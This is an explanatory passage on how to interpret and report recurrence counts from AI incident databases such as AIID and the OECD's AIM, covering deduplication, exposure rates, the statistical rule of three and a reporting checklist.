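Correcting records can also lower a total. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to move a product out of the developer field if it was entered there by mistake, which reduces the number of incidents that list the product as a developer. They ask researchers who count by entity to record the date they accessed or exported the data. The same precaution makes sense for AIM, because the OECD is reclassifying its records from before November 2024.

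### What a count can support

A count can show that a harm has recurred if it includes at least two well-documented events that meet a stated definition of a repeat. It can show this without a figure for exposure, even if many other cases went unrecorded.

After cleaning, a count can also give a minimum. If an analyst confirms that six records describe six different people, at least six people were reportedly harmed. The AIID records allegations, though, and a lawsuit may later fail. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most harms, since so many others go unreported. That is likely for harmful conversations but less safe to assume for deaths. A single death often produces several stories, so AIM's 77 records do not establish that 77 people died.

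Counts are also useful for deciding what to investigate. Five similar complaints about one product in a month give a regulator good reason to ask the company for its logs, even if all five later turn out to have different causes. The incident records alone will rarely show whether the causes are the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level information, which suits broad classification. In its example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, the recorded cause was "distributional bias", which doesn't tell an engineer enough to repair the chatbot.

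Companies can collect more detailed evidence about their own systems, but outsiders usually cannot see it. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it does not require the authorities to combine or publish those reports.

### Rates, rankings and repairs

A count alone does not give a rate, which also requires a figure for exposure. Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare safety unless the comparison includes a defensible exposure figure and a clear account of coverage bias.

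Rankings of developers have the same weakness. Suppose company A's chatbot has 30 recorded incidents and 300 million users, and company B's has 10 incidents and 20 million users. A has three times as many incidents, but B has five times as many per user. Even the per-user comparison would be unfair if journalists reported A's failures more often, or if A's users had longer or more sensitive conversations. A developer may also have a high total because it sells many products.

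A falling count does not prove that a repair worked, because people may have stopped using the product or newspapers may have stopped covering the problem. A single new failure of the same kind in the repaired version shows that the repair was incomplete. Showing that a repair succeeded is harder, because an absence of failures is informative only if there were enough opportunities to fail.

### The rule of three

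Under the statistical rule of three, if none of n independent opportunities produced a harmful event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

The 3 comes from a short calculation. If the chance of harm on each occasion is p, the chance of no harm on n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

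(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is approximately e^(−np), so np is approximately −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Dividing by n gives p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose a robotaxi company repairs its siren software, and the cars then meet 600 ambulances without blocking one. The rate of obstructions is probably no higher than 3 in 600, or 1 in 200. This is good evidence of improvement if the cars used to block 1 ambulance in 100, but not if they used to block 1 in 500, because they would then have had about a 30% chance of a clean record even without the repair.

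The rule is difficult to apply to incident databases for two reasons. The first is that they do not record n. A database may contain no obstruction since the repair, but it cannot tell a reader whether the cars met 600 ambulances or six. With six, the rule's upper limit would be 50%, which is useless. (The exact formula gives 39%, because the approximation is poor for so few occasions.)

The other obstacle is incomplete recording. If a database records only a tenth of obstructions and has recorded none after 600 encounters, the upper limit on the rate of *recorded* obstructions is 1 in 200. The limit on the rate of all obstructions is ten times higher, at 1 in 20. In general, the limit is 3/(n × s), where n is the number of encounters and s is the share of obstructions recorded. This share also falls when software misclassifies a repeat as further coverage of an old event. When s is unknown,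 one cannot calculate the limit.

A company's own logs could solve both problems if they recorded every encounter and every obstruction, and if those encounters resembled future ones. For example, a record of six hundred encounters with ambulances on quiet roads would not help much in predicting obstructions in heavy traffic.

### A checklist for reporting a count

Anyone who publishes a recurrence count should give readers the following information:

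1. What counts as a repeat, and whether the number refers to people, events or records.
2. The database, the search terms and filters, and the date of the search.
3. The totals before and after removing duplicates, hazards and composite narratives.
4. Whether the dates are those of the harm, the news story or a later lawsuit.
5. The exposure in each period and its source, or a statement that it is unknown.
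6. Any changes in press coverage, definitions, software or entity records that could have affected the total.
7. Which conclusions the evidence supports, and which are guesses.

A short summary of the AIM records on chatbots and self-harm might read: "AIM had 8 matching US records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles about general patterns, researchers found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The number of relevant conversations may have roughly tripled. Nobody knows what share of harms AIM recorded."
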